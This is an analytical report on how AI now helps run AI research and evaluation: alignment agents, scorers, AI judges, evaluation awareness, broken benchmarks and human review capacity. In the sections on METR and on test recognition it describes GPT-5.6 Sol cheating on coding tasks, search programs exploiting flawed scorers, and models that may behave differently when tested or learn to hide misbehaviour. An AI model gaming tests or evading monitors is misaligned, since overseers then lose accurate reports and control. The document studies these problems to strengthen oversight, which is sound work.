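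People had already settled the main trade-offs through the scoring rule. The researchers scored a method on each benchmark by the fraction of the gap it closed between the untrained model's score and a perfect score. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies *n* numbers and takes the *n*th root. A method that closed 90% of the gap on one benchmark and 10% on another would get 50% from an ordinary average, but only 30% from this rule. A method that made no progress on one benchmark would get zero. The agents therefore could not sacrifice one benchmark to do well on the rest. They also could not use a method that significantly harmed the model's performance on tests of knowledge, mathematics or following instructions.

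The best methods closed 26% to 96% of the distance, depending on the failure. They also beat the untrained model on benchmarks the agents had never seen, and worked on larger models. For comparison, 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety submitted 30 ideas for seven of the failures, spending up to eight hours on each. The best agent method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours.

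This overstates the agents' advantage, because the researchers could not see their results and revise their ideas. The agents' figure is also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which would have scored well by luck. Chen and colleagues say the result supports a division of labour in which a person chooses or builds the benchmarks, agents search for promising methods, and people refine the methods.

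The test of direction used the same human ideas. Thirty runs began from a researcher's idea, which the agents had to try faithfully before changing or abandoning it. In another thirty, the agents chose their own direction, and the two groups performed about equally well. Giving five agents five different human ideas did not help either.

In the April project, different starting points helped a great deal, but those were vague hints. The August ideas were specific, and specific ideas had not helped in April either. The August agents also used a newer model and began by reading a shared survey of published methods. They stayed close to what they read, and 98% of their methods for sycophancy followed one published technique. So even the runs without a researcher's direction drew heavily on human ideas, and Chen and colleagues caution that the comparison does not test whether human ideas help.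 It suggests only that a person may no longer need to choose among those ideas when a problem has a good benchmark.

The study also tested a case closer to AI shaping its own successor. Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet been through most of Anthropic's alignment training. People had listed the ten failures to correct, and Sonnet 5 could create training data but not propose new training methods. In about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, it found a set of roughly 2,400 examples that closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. Anthropic did not test whether the gains would persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks.

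All of this depends on somebody noticing the failure first. A new or rare kind of misbehaviour has no benchmark, so the agents have no score to improve. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model to predict such failures from earlier generations, which would give AI a role in deciding what counts as a problem.

### Choosing the next step

Between choosing a research question and carrying out a given task, a researcher makes many smaller decisions about what to try next. Anthropic tested Claude on these decisions using sessions from January to March 2026 in which its researchers worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as a training run that kept crashing. It found 129 moments when the researcher took a detour before getting back on track. Various Claude models saw only the work up to that point and suggested a next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session turned out,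 judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea.

Anthropic deliberately chose moments where the researcher's next move left room for improvement. At those moments, Opus 4.5, the best model of November 2025, beat the researcher's choice 51% of the time, and by April 2026 Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time. On a separate set of 127 moments where the researcher's next move was already strong, the models did so only about 20% of the time.

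How often a model would win in ordinary work depends on the mix of moments. If a share *q* of them resemble the detours and the rest resemble the strong moves, its overall win rate is

0.64*q* + 0.20(1 − *q*)

This exceeds one half only if *q* is greater than 0.30/0.44, or about 0.68. The model's suggestion would therefore be the better choice only if the researcher were going astray in more than two thirds of cases. If the researcher were going astray in half of cases, the model's suggestion would win 42% of the time.

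The calculation is only illustrative. Nobody has measured *q*, and most decisions are probably neither clear detours nor clearly strong. The formula also combines a 64% figure for the best model with a 20% figure that Anthropic gives for its models in general. With only 129 moments, the sampling error on the 64% is about eight percentage points either way. The threshold would be about 0.83 if the true figure were 56%, and about 0.58 if it were 72%. The judge was a Claude model that had information about how the human's choice worked out, but nobody carried out the model's suggestion to compare the results. Counting wins also gives a slightly better plot the same weight as a week of saved work.

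Even so, the two results together suggest that a researcher could follow such a model's advice when she is about to take a detour and trust her own judgement the rest of the time. She would have to recognise those moments, though, which takes some of the judgement she would be relying on the model for.

### The dispute over research taste

Anthropic objects to its own evidence on the grounds that choosing which problems to work on may matter most, and that without this judgement Claude would be a capable assistant that could not drive AI progress by itself. It also says nobody knows whether current training methods can produce this judgement. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents still struggle with research judgement and with planning experiments.

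Anthropic replies that taste may be like other skills that AI systems once lacked and later acquired, such as explaining why a joke is funny. It also argues that AI research may need less taste than people think. Ideas that transform the field arrive years apart, and in between researchers mostly scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. Many cheap experiments might then make up for weaker judgement. The weak-to-strong project offers some support for this, because the agents succeeded in several directions that the researchers had expected to fail. Wen and colleagues add that if results are the only test of taste, researchers may need a diverse set of ideas more than taste.

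But trying many ideas works only when each attempt takes little time and compute. In the two alignment projects, a training run took between half an hour and two hours on a small model and ended with a score. A company cannot do a hundred full-scale training runs and keep the best one. Choosing the right attempt beforehand matters more when each one takes more compute, so taste should matter most in the largest decisions about compute.

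There is better evidence that models can learn part of research taste. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) defines research taste as the ability to pick interesting problems, design experiments and interpret the results, and tests the last two. Models worked on eight open-ended research tasks, and the same coding agent implemented every model's experiments so that differences in programming skill would not affect the scores. A model that matched a human expert's score with half the experimental compute would count as having twice the expert's taste. Sherburn recruited 24 experts and compared the models with the best expert attempt on each task. The strongest model, Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as compute-efficient as the experts (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost.

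How fast models are improving depends on the measure. Frontier models' compute efficiency has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Sherburn found no such acceleration in final performance on the tasks, which doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. Anyone who expects humans to lose their advantage in taste soon needs to explain why compute efficiency is the better measure.

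*TasteVal* also leaves out the choice of problem, where the objection is strongest. *Can AI Out-Research My PhD Advisor?* (Hall and Myers, 2026) examines both kinds of judgement in political economy. The newest models designed better studies than those a leading political scientist had published, but they "mostly fail to pick better questions". Political economy is very different from AI development, but Anthropic likewise describes Claude as strong at carrying out experiments and weaker at choosing goals.

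AI systems can already choose their own research questions if people let them. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Clune, 2026) presents The AI Scientist, a system that generates ideas, runs experiments, writes the paper and reviews it. It can start from a topic and code template that people provide, or explore more widely without a template. One of its manuscripts passed the first round of peer review at a workshop that accepts 70% of submissions. This is a modest standard, and meeting it is only weak evidence that the research question was worth asking.

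The evidence therefore supports the idea that models can learn to design experiments, but there is much less evidence about whether they can learn to choose problems. One possible reason is that the quality of an experiment becomes clear within hours or days, while the quality of a research agenda may take years to become clear, so there is far less feedback to train on. If so, models could surpass researchers at designing experiments well before they could be trusted to choose an agenda.

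Anthropic argues that research would speed up even if Claude never developed good research taste. People would spend most of their time setting directions and Claude would do the rest, so each researcher would steer far more work. Researchers would still set the objectives, but they would have less attention for each project and for the sub-goals that agents set within it.

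## Who writes and grades the evaluations

A goal can guide research or training only after someone has turned it into a measurement. In the weak-to-strong project, however freely the agents worked, they competed on a scoring rubric that people had written. In everyday development, AI also helps build the tests and grade the results.

### From a property to a threshold

People choose what an evaluation measures, such as whether a model can do AI research, but they can't always measure what they would like to. Epoch AI's *9 big questions benchmarks can help answer* (2026) names two obstacles to testing a model's ability to do AI research. The most consequential research happens inside companies that outsiders can't see into, and testing at a realistic scale takes a great deal of compute. Chan and colleagues point out that it is also hard to tell whether safety is improving, because a model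 may try to hide its misbehaviour. Developers may therefore have much better measurements of what their models can do than of how those models will behave.

OpenAI lists writing evaluations among the jobs its researchers must do to get an improvement into a core model. AI can generate some of the data, but OpenAI's agents still usually fail to build training and testing environments without help.

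The scorer grades each attempt. It may be a set of automatic checks for a programming task, or a model with a list of criteria for a written answer. People still grade some work. In the Remote Labor Index, a benchmark made from real freelance projects, they compare an AI system's work with a human freelancer's.

The test runs largely automatically, but somebody has to decide which tools the model gets, how long it may work and how to word the instructions. These choices can change the result. In its June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) said that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats.

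Models also help interpret the results by drawing charts and finding patterns across many runs. A person usually decides whether a surprising score means the model has improved or the test is faulty.

The last step is to set a threshold and decide whether the model has reached it. People write the thresholds in safety frameworks. No single benchmark measures some of these thresholds, such as a fivefold acceleration in AI progress, so people have to judge from a collection of scores whether the model has reached them.

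People therefore still choose the property to evaluate and the threshold, while models do more of the work in between. The scorer matters most during that work because an automated search can use it thousands of times before a person looks at any results.

### The scorer in an automated search

AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, improves computer programs by trial and selection. A user gives it a description of the problem, a simple starting program and an evaluation function, which is code that runs a candidate program and returns one or more scores. Google's Gemini models propose changes to the program. AlphaEvolve scores each new version with the evaluation function, stores it in a database and bases the next round of changes on the better versions.

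A run can last several days and produce tens of thousands of programs, many of them thousands of lines long. Nobody reads them all. AlphaEvolve cannot modify the evaluation function, according to Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking*, a Google DeepMind study of how mathematicians use the system. Whoever settles the function has therefore decided in advance which of any two programs will count as better. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* (2026) writes the target of such a search as

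*p*\* = arg max *V*(*p*)

where *p* is a program and *V* is its score. The user's intentions enter the search mainly through *V*, since the written description only influences which programs the models propose.

This also makes small mistakes in the scorer dangerous. Suppose one program in a thousand earns a top score through a flaw in *V* without solving the problem. A person who examined a single program would almost certainly not see the flaw. A search that tried 10,000 independent programs would have a more than 99.99% chance (1 − 0.999^10,000) of finding at least one that exploits it. In AlphaEvolve, new programs build on the best earlier ones, so once one program exploited the flaw, the search would probably produce more that did.

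When the scorer is sound, the same process can be very productive. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a scheduling rule, found by the system, that recovers an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources and had been in use for over a year. The system also found a way to divide up a large matrix multiplication that made the operation 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so it had helped to speed up the training of the models it depends on.

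A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) called the system a core component of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next AI chips. In two days, the system had found better rules for what to discard from a computer's fast memory, a job that had taken people months. It also cut the extra data that Spanner, Google's database, writes to storage by 20%. One outside customer, the payments company Klarna, used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. These are the developer's own figures, and they mostly concern speed and efficiency, which a program can measure easily and with little dispute.

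### Who writes the evaluation function

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the evaluation function as typically provided by the user. But the user no longer has to write it. In the study by Bäuerle and colleagues, eleven mathematicians ran more than 2,300 experiments over three months. They could describe a problem in a sentence or two, and an AI assistant would draft the starting program and the evaluation function. They tried the draft on a small scale, looked at pictures of the results and asked for changes. Another AI agent checked the set-up for known loopholes before the expensive search began.

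Even so, programs often raised the score without making progress on the problem. One participant recalled that often, when they "thought it was doing well, it was cheating." The mathematicians had to notice that something was wrong, work out why and close the loophole. Some of them rarely wrote code, but they knew roughly what a good answer should look like, so they could correct a scorer they hadn't written.

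They also had to decide how much credit to give partial success. One mathematician wanted to slice all the edges of a shape with as few flat cuts as possible. A function that counted only complete solutions would score a near miss the same as any other failure. Giving credit for slicing most of the edges would guide the search, but the mathematician warned that "the 99% case is very different from the 100% case." The team gave partial credit with a high penalty for every missed edge. The size of that penalty is part of the objective, although it looks like a technical detail.

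A user can also get the score they asked for without getting the result they need. *Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) applies AlphaEvolve to algebraic geometry and scores candidate formulas on a finite list of test cases. It warns that correctness is "inseparable from the specification of the scoring function". A formula that works on every listed case may fail on another, so a mathematician still has to prove that it holds in general.

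### When AI grades AI

A program can time another program, but it is much harder to write one that determines whether an agent did what a researcher wanted, so Anthropic and OpenAI both use a model to judge this. Claude judged the outcomes behind Anthropic's 76% success rate on the most open-ended coding tasks, and an agent classified the outcomes behind OpenAI's rates. Anthropic cautions that changes in workload can cause short-term swings in its figures. Neither company published, alongside its success rates, how often people agreed with the model's judgments.

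Anthropic checked for bias when a Claude judge compared models' suggestions with researchers' next steps. The judge rarely preferred the model's suggestion when the researcher's step was already strong. This suggests that the judge doesn't simply favour Claude, but it doesn't show that its individual judgments are right.

A judge may also share a bias with the model it grades, even if it doesn't favour that model. Models from one company learn from similar data through similar training methods, so they may make the same mistakes and accept the same unsound arguments. If an agent wrongly treats a test as covering every important case, a judge that makes the same mistake will pass the work.

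Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each miss 10% of failed tasks. If their errors are independent, only 1% of failed tasks will get past both. But if they miss the same tasks, the full 10% will still get through, and the judges' agreement will make the result look more reliable than it is. A judge from another company may share fewer errors with the first, but evaluators have to measure the overlap to find out.

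The instructions given to a judge can bias it too. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (2026) tested a model that accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos after seeing a few graded examples. The test kept the answers the same and varied only the balance of accepted and rejected examples. When most of the examples were acceptances, measured accuracy rose by as much as 26.8 percentage points on one benchmark and 15.6 on another. An equally large majority of rejections did not lower the scores. Balancing the examples removed the inflation, but the judge remained unreliable on individual answers. The experiment used only one pair of models, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. Still, it shows how someone could raise a reported score substantially without changing the model being evaluated or the questions.

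### Checking a judge on a sample

People don't have to grade every case to correct a biased judge. They can grade a random sample themselves, measure how far the judge's grades differ from theirs on average, and adjust the overall result:

corrected rate = judge's rate on all cases + mean of (human grade − judge grade) on the audited cases

Suppose the judge reports a success rate of 76%, and people audit 200 cases. They find that the judge passed work that had failed in 16 cases (8%) and failed work that had succeeded in 4 (2%). If a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0, the mean difference between the people's scores and the judge's is (4 − 16) / 200, or −6 percentage points, so the corrected rate is 70%. The audit is invented, and Anthropic's real figure could need a larger correction or none.

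The correction is uncertain because another sample of 200 would give a slightly different answer. The difference between the two grades is −1 in 8% of cases, +1 in 2% and 0 in the rest, so its variance is 0.10 − 0.06², or 0.0964. Dividing by 200 and taking the square root gives a standard error of about 2.2 points, and a 95% confidence interval of roughly 66% to 74%. The interval treats the judge's 76% as exact, which is nearly true if the judge has graded thousands of cases.

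The judge still reduces the number of cases people need to grade. With human grades alone, the same 200 cases would have given a standard error of about 3.2 points, and people would have needed to grade about 435 cases to match the precision of the combined method. The example also shows that a high rate of agreement doesn't guarantee an accurate success rate. People and the judge agreed on 90% of the cases, yet the success rate based on the judge's grades was six points too high, because most of the judge's errors counted failures as successes.

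This method is a form of prediction-powered inference. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compared it with an older method from medical testing. The older method estimates how often the judge passes good work and how often it passes bad work, then uses those two rates to correct the judge's overall pass rate. Both methods remove the bias in large samples, but prediction-powered inference gave more precise estimates.

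In simulations in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), statistical tests on raw judge scores showed nonexistent differences between two systems. With the correction, false positives stayed near the intended rate, even when the judge had several biases at once. The paper's software requires at least 15 human-graded cases before it reports any statistics on a judge's scores, because such corrections can perform badly with very few.

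An audit works only if the sample is random and the human grades are right. A reviewer who reads the judge's explanation before grading may simply agree with it. The correction may also stop working when the model changes. If developers train a model against the judge, the model may learn to produce the kind of work that the judge wrongly passes, and an audit done before that training won't reveal it.

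At the error rates above, people would have to grade about 3,700 cases to narrow the interval to one percentage point either way. If a serious failure occurs once in a thousand tasks, a random audit of 200 tasks has only an 18% chance of including at least one. The method can correct an average success rate with little human grading, but a developer that wants to find rare and dangerous behaviour has to look for it deliberately.

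### Three results for one model

Evaluators sometimes know what a model did but still have to decide how to score it. METR's time horizon is the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* reports that METR gave GPT-5.6 Sol more than a hundred coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day.

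METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies the task forbids. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same standard set-up. The model's result depended on how METR treated those attempts.

| Treatment of detected cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
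|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Counting cheating as failure may understate the model's ability, since the model might have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a capable model. METR considered none of the three figures a robust measurement.

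The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, and the difference comes entirely from a rule that people chose. METR still judged that the model would not enable fully automated AI research and did not meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for self-improvement. It relied on the long-term trend in AI capabilities and on other benchmark scores that OpenAI supplied. When a measurement fails, an outside evaluator may have to rely more on the company whose model it is evaluating.

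METR also found the cheating somewhat reassuring, because the model misbehaved openly enough for people to notice, which suggested that they would notice more dangerous tendencies too. METR said it could become more concerned if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would then need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell whether the models were cheating less or hiding it.

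### Models that recognise tests

A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measured how well models can tell evaluations from real use. The researchers, from LASR Labs, the UK AI Security Institute and elsewhere, collected 746 records of model activity, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. They showed the records to twelve models and asked them, in several ways, which kind each was.

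Each model's score is an AUROC, the probability that the model rates a randomly chosen test as more likely to be a test than a randomly chosen record of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and telling the two apart perfectly would score 1. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89. The newest model from each of the three companies scored highest in its family, so later models may well do better.

These figures show what models can do when asked. Li and colleagues did not measure how often a model thinks about the matter unprompted, or whether it acts on its suspicion. The measurement also has biases. About 11% of the variation in scores for real-use records came from which model produced the record, and no single set of questions worked well for every model.

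One way to make tests less recognisable is to take a real conversation and have the model under test rewrite the last answer. Li and colleagues found that traces of the original model remained even when they replaced the last nine messages.

Evidence on how often models suspect a test without being prompted is patchier. *SayDo* (November 2026) studied models that control robots, looking at hazardous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible. The models appeared to suspect a test in 19% of single-response episodes and 6% of episodes in which they acted step by step and saw the results. Most of these cases came from DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which behaved unsafely in 24% of the episodes where it appeared to suspect a test and 39% of those where it didn't.

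If the model's suspicion that it was being tested caused the safer behaviour, the test would understate how often the model is unsafe in real use. But the most obviously dangerous tasks may also look the most like tests, and a model might handle them more carefully just because they are dangerous. *SayDo* finds no systematic effect of suspicion on outcomes. In one episode, the model reasoned that it was probably in a test where the right answer might be to refuse, but it carried on because it decided that the testers wanted it to.

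Other research is just as mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews experiments in which researchers made models more or less aware of being tested. Safety-related behaviour shifted, but the size and direction varied between models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work that found little effect when reasoning models said they were in a test.

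Counting explicit mentions of testing also misses suspicions that a model does not state in its reasoning. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found very few such mentions in its experiments and treats the count as a lower bound.

In practice, evaluators often can't tell which case they are in. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* notes that one outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment because the model appeared to recognise the evaluation. That refusal gave the developer more information than a passing score alone would have.

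### Faulty answer keys

Mistakes in a benchmark can mislead developers even when the model doesn't misbehave. SWE-bench Verified, a standard test of programming ability that OpenAI first published in August 2024, gives a model a real codebase and a bug report, then checks its repair with automatic tests. Although people had reviewed all 500 tasks, OpenAI recommended abandoning the benchmark in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* in February 2026. OpenAI had audited 138 tasks that one of its older models could not solve consistently, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Some of the tests rejected repairs that worked. The tasks also came from public code that models may have seen in training.

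Even if every task outside the audit is sound, about 16% of the benchmark's tasks are faulty. If the tests for those tasks rejected every legitimate solution, a model without prior knowledge could score at most about 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%. Much of the remaining improvement possible may therefore have depended on models remembering or guessing what the faulty tests required.

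OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro instead, but later withdrew that recommendation too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* explains that some tasks were too strict, too vague or misleading. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks AI models, had already dropped the benchmark because some models copied solutions from the projects' histories.

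Such errors can lower a score, when an overly strict test rejects good work, or raise it, when a model passes by using a leaked solution. They affect more than public rankings, because OpenAI uses coding evaluations in safety decisions under its Preparedness Framework and warns that flawed ones can also distort research priorities. A bad answer key could therefore affect whether a model is judged to have reached a threshold and which projects get compute.

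### Held-out tests, outside evaluators and proofs

A critic could conclude that humans increasingly control evaluation in name only. If models draft the tests, grade the answers and recognise when they are being tested, the people who approve the results may not understand them. Developers have several ways to get independent evidence, though each addresses only some of these problems.

Developers keep a held-out test away from the model and the agents improving it, so the test can expose a method that works only on familiar questions. The alignment experiments in the previous section used such tests to check whether the agents' methods worked on unseen benchmarks. But a held-out test that uses the same faulty scorer will repeat its errors. Held-out tests also become less informative with repeated use. If a team tries twenty equally good methods on a test with a standard error of two points,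 the top score will be nearly four points above the average by luck alone.

Outside evaluators can run their own tests and decide how to count the results. METR did both with GPT-5.6 Sol, but it worked under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its post before publication. METR says the review was meant to protect confidential information and changed none of its conclusions. OpenAI could still have legally blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". Evaluators embedded in the companies (discussed in a later section) might see more, but they would need the freedom to publish unwelcome findings.

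Formal proof offers the firmest evidence where it applies. A proof checker is a program that accepts a mathematical argument only if every step follows from the rules, regardless of how persuasive the argument sounds or which model wrote it. Chip design can use similar methods. When AlphaEvolve proposed removing unnecessary parts of an arithmetic circuit, Google DeepMind required verification that the new circuit still worked correctly before adding it to a forthcoming chip.

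People still have to check that the formal statement matches what they mean, since a checker will accept a valid proof of the wrong theorem. *The Calibration Turn in AI-Assisted Research* stresses that this approach works only where a checker is available. Engineers can specify exactly what an arithmetic circuit should do, but nobody can yet define an honest model or a worthwhile research programme as precisely. To evaluate those, a developer has to rely on judges, samples and people who know the work well enough to recognise a wrong answer.

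## What human review amounts to as output grows

People who can recognise a wrong answer have limited time to look for one. Suppose a team has 40 hours a week to review changes to its code, and a careful review takes 24 minutes. The team can carefully review 100 changes a week. If agents raise the number of changes to 800, the team can carefully review only one in eight. The reviewers could instead spend three minutes on each change, and the records would show that a person had approved all 800.

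Suppose also that 5% of changes contain a serious defect, and that a careful review catches 80% of the defects in the changes it covers. When reviewers check all of 100 changes, they catch four of the five defects and one escapes. When output grows to 800 changes, there are 40 defects. Reviewers who still check only 100 changes, picked at random, will see about five of those defects and catch four, so 36 escape. An eightfold increase in output has led to a 36-fold increase in escaped defects. If the agents made half as many mistakes, 18 would still escape. The defect rate would have to fall from 5% to about 0.14% before only one defect escaped again.

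### What widens or narrows the oversight gap

In Chan and colleagues' terms, the demand for oversight is 320 hours, the time needed to review all 800 changes carefully. The team's capacity is 40 hours. If deadlines leave time for only 25 of those hours, the team achieves 25 hours of oversight, and the gap is 295 hours. Hours are a crude measure because oversight also requires understanding, but the example shows why a company with capable reviewers and good tools can still have a wide gap.

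Chan and colleagues argue that automation could raise or lower both the amount of oversight researchers can provide and the amount needed. Agents that take over routine coding and experiments leave researchers more time for oversight. But researchers may spend that time making models more capable, which increases the need for oversight. A company might also employ fewer researchers, leaving fewer people to check the work. In the extreme case, a handful of people would decide whether to develop and deploy dangerous capabilities, with few checks on them from inside or outside the company.

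Agents also leave far more evidence than people do, including logs, written reasoning and records of the network's internal activity. A company can monitor agents continuously, which its staff would not accept for themselves, and automated tools may search the records more cheaply or thoroughly than a person could. But the research may become harder to follow, for instance if it relies on new mathematics, and an AI system's errors may be harder to notice than a colleague's.

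Better models could reduce the need for human review by making fewer mistakes than people. They may also make more, because of limited ability, because training has rewarded them for gaming a scorer, or because somebody has tampered with their training data. They also produce more work per hour for people to check. If progress speeds up, each decision matters more, because the next model could be a bigger jump in capability than new models are today.

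Chan and colleagues offer high-level programming languages as a hopeful analogy. These languages let people write complex software that behaves roughly as intended without working in the machine's own instructions, so people can control something they never read. But the compiler, which translates their code into those instructions, follows fixed rules, its bugs are rare, and programmers have had years to learn where it fails. AI companies replace their agents every few months, and each new model may fail in different ways.

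### Who decides when the reviewer doesn't know

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole modeled what happens to authority in this situation. A principal has the formal right to choose a project, and both the principal and a subordinate, called the agent, can investigate the options. The projects look alike to anyone who hasn't studied them, and some are bad enough that nobody would pick one at random.

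The principal becomes informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*. A principal who is informed chooses the project she likes best. If only the subordinate is informed, he proposes his own favourite, and she accepts because it is better for her than doing nothing. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The subordinate therefore really decides in a share of cases equal to

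(1 − *E*)*e*

We can apply this to the code reviewers by assuming that the coding agents understand the options 95% of the time. With 100 changes, the reviewers can inform themselves about every one, so *E* is 1 and the agents decide nothing in practice. With 800 changes, the reviewers can still inform themselves about only 100, so *E* falls to 0.125 and the agents' share of the decisions rises to 0.875 × 0.95, or about 83%. The reviewers have the same formal authority in both cases and can still reject any change.

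How much this costs them depends on what Aghion and Tirole call congruence, the degree to which the two sides want the same thing. Let *B* be the principal's benefit from her own favourite project and α the fraction of it that she gets, on average, from the subordinate's favourite. Before counting the cost of her effort, she can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*

Overloaded reviewers still get about 94% of the benefit of full review if α is 0.98, but only 54% if α is 0.5. Losing real authority is therefore not always harmful.

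The model also explains why trust reduces checking. The principal gains (1 − α*e*)*B* per unit of a small increase in *E*. This is about 0.07*B* when α is 0.98 and about 0.53*B* when α is 0.5, so a reviewer who believes the agents share her aims has little reason to study each change. However, she acts on her belief about α, not its true value. If a new AI model shares her aims less than the last one did, she could learn this by checking, but she has stopped checking because the last one was good.

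Aghion and Tirole list overload among the causes of subordinates' real authority. A principal with more subordinates, or more projects per subordinate, learns less about each project. Urgent decisions have a similar effect because they leave her less time to inform herself. In their model, she may gain from overload, since subordinates work harder at finding good projects when they expect to get their way.

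The model was developed for firms and employees, so applying it to AI laboratories is an inference. The part about effort applies poorly, because there is little reason to think that a coding agent tries harder when it is unlikely to be overruled. An AI agent also doesn't necessarily stay silent when it is uninformed. It may misunderstand a bug and still confidently propose a repair, which an overloaded reviewer may approve. Agents would then decide more cases than the formula implies, some of them badly.

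### Code review under pressure

The eightfold increase in output in the example matches the rise in merged code per engineer at Anthropic since 2024. An engineer who used to spend an hour a day reading colleagues' code would now need eight hours to read her share at the same speed. Anthropic says human code review has become a bottleneck, as Amdahl's law predicts.

It is mildly reassuring that human review is a bottleneck, because review would not delay anything if engineers were approving everything unread. But the bottleneck also creates pressure to review less carefully or to automate the review.

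Anthropic has added an automated reviewer, Claude, which checks each proposed change for bugs, security flaws and other defects before it can merge. The company examined the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, its public chat service, and found that automated review of every change would have caught roughly a third of them before they reached users.

Those bugs had already got past whatever checks Anthropic had at the time, so catching a third of them adds to human review, though the other two thirds would still have escaped. If escaped defects would otherwise grow in proportion to code, an eightfold increase in code would raise them about fivefold with the automated reviewer. The result leaves out false alarms, which take up reviewers' time. Anthropic presents the test as Claude catching the mistakes of excellent engineers. Claude may do worse on code it wrote itself, for the same reason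 that an AI judge can share the blind spots of the model it grades.

Evidence from other programmers is more encouraging. A study of 802 developers by He and colleagues (July 2026) found 2.09 times as many pull requests, which are proposed changes that need approval before joining the main code. The share of proposals that reviewers accepted (the merge rate) and the share of changes that developers later undid (the revert rate) both stayed flat.

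The flat merge and revert rates are evidence against a collapse in quality. The merge rate should have fallen if the extra changes had been much worse and reviewers had noticed, and the revert rate should have risen if reviewers had let many more serious faults through. Reviewers may still have become less careful, because better code and less attentive reviewers could produce the same merge rate. The revert rate also misses faults that developers don't find, and those they repair with a new change, as they often do. Even at a constant revert rate, doubling the number of merged changes doubles the number of reverts.

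According to Anthropic's own records, its staff have corrected, redirected or taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year, even on the most complex and open-ended tasks. Anthropic treats the decline as evidence that Claude writes code that works. It probably is, at least in part, but as with OpenAI's intervention rate, the decline could also mean that people are catching fewer mistakes.

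### Reviewers' time and escaped defects

Chan and colleagues propose two measures that could help separate these explanations. The first is the share of time researchers spend on each activity, which a company would measure with software that uses AI to classify what is on their screens, and then report. The categories would distinguish primary research, such as designing experiments, from prompting agents, reviewing their output and debugging it.

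This would show how much time people spend on oversight, but not how good the oversight is. If reviewers doubled their hours while output grew eightfold, each change would get, on average, a quarter of the review time it used to. Two people can also spend ten minutes on the same file and concentrate very differently, and the software would miss a researcher who works out on the walk home what is wrong with an experiment. Chan and colleagues also expect employees to have privacy concerns.

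The other measure tracks defects directly. A company would randomly sample AI-generated work, such as pull requests, data analyses and logs of how an agent monitored a training run. For each item, it would record whether a person reviewed it, what kind of review it was and how much AI helped with the review. It would also record any defects, how serious they were, and whether somebody found them during review, between review and production, or once the work was in use.

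This is useful because it allows levels of review to be compared. If people intervene less and fewer defects escape, the agents have probably improved, but if more defects escape, people are probably missing more. If careful review and a quick look let through the same share of defects in similar work, the careful review is adding little. The work has to be similar because companies are likely to review their riskiest changes most carefully, which could make careful review look worse than it is.

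Chan and colleagues expect this to take more effort than any other oversight measure they recommend to companies. Engineers can usually agree on whether a program is broken, but researchers may disagree for years about whether an analysis is flawed. People and agents write much of the work together, so the company would need to track who wrote what. The count also includes only the defects that someone has found, and tests designed around human mistakes may be worse at finding those of AI systems. Chan and colleagues rate the results as moderately to highly sensitive because they could reveal that a company's oversight is poor, which gives companies a reason not to publish them.

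### Monitoring a billion decisions

Companies review the code agents produce and also monitor what agents do while they work, but people see a far smaller fraction of the actions than of the code. On Anthropic's most-used internal platform, an automated monitor checks every action before the agent carries it out. Mint reports that the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions in August 2026 and that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000, or at least 21,000 that month.

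After agents have acted, a separate system examines transcripts of what they did. It flags roughly 100,000 a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases go to people, or one case for every 2,000 flagged transcripts. Business Today reports that the system flags one or two transcripts per thousand. If these figures describe the same traffic, the system examines between 50 and 100 million transcripts a week, and people see about one in every one to two million.

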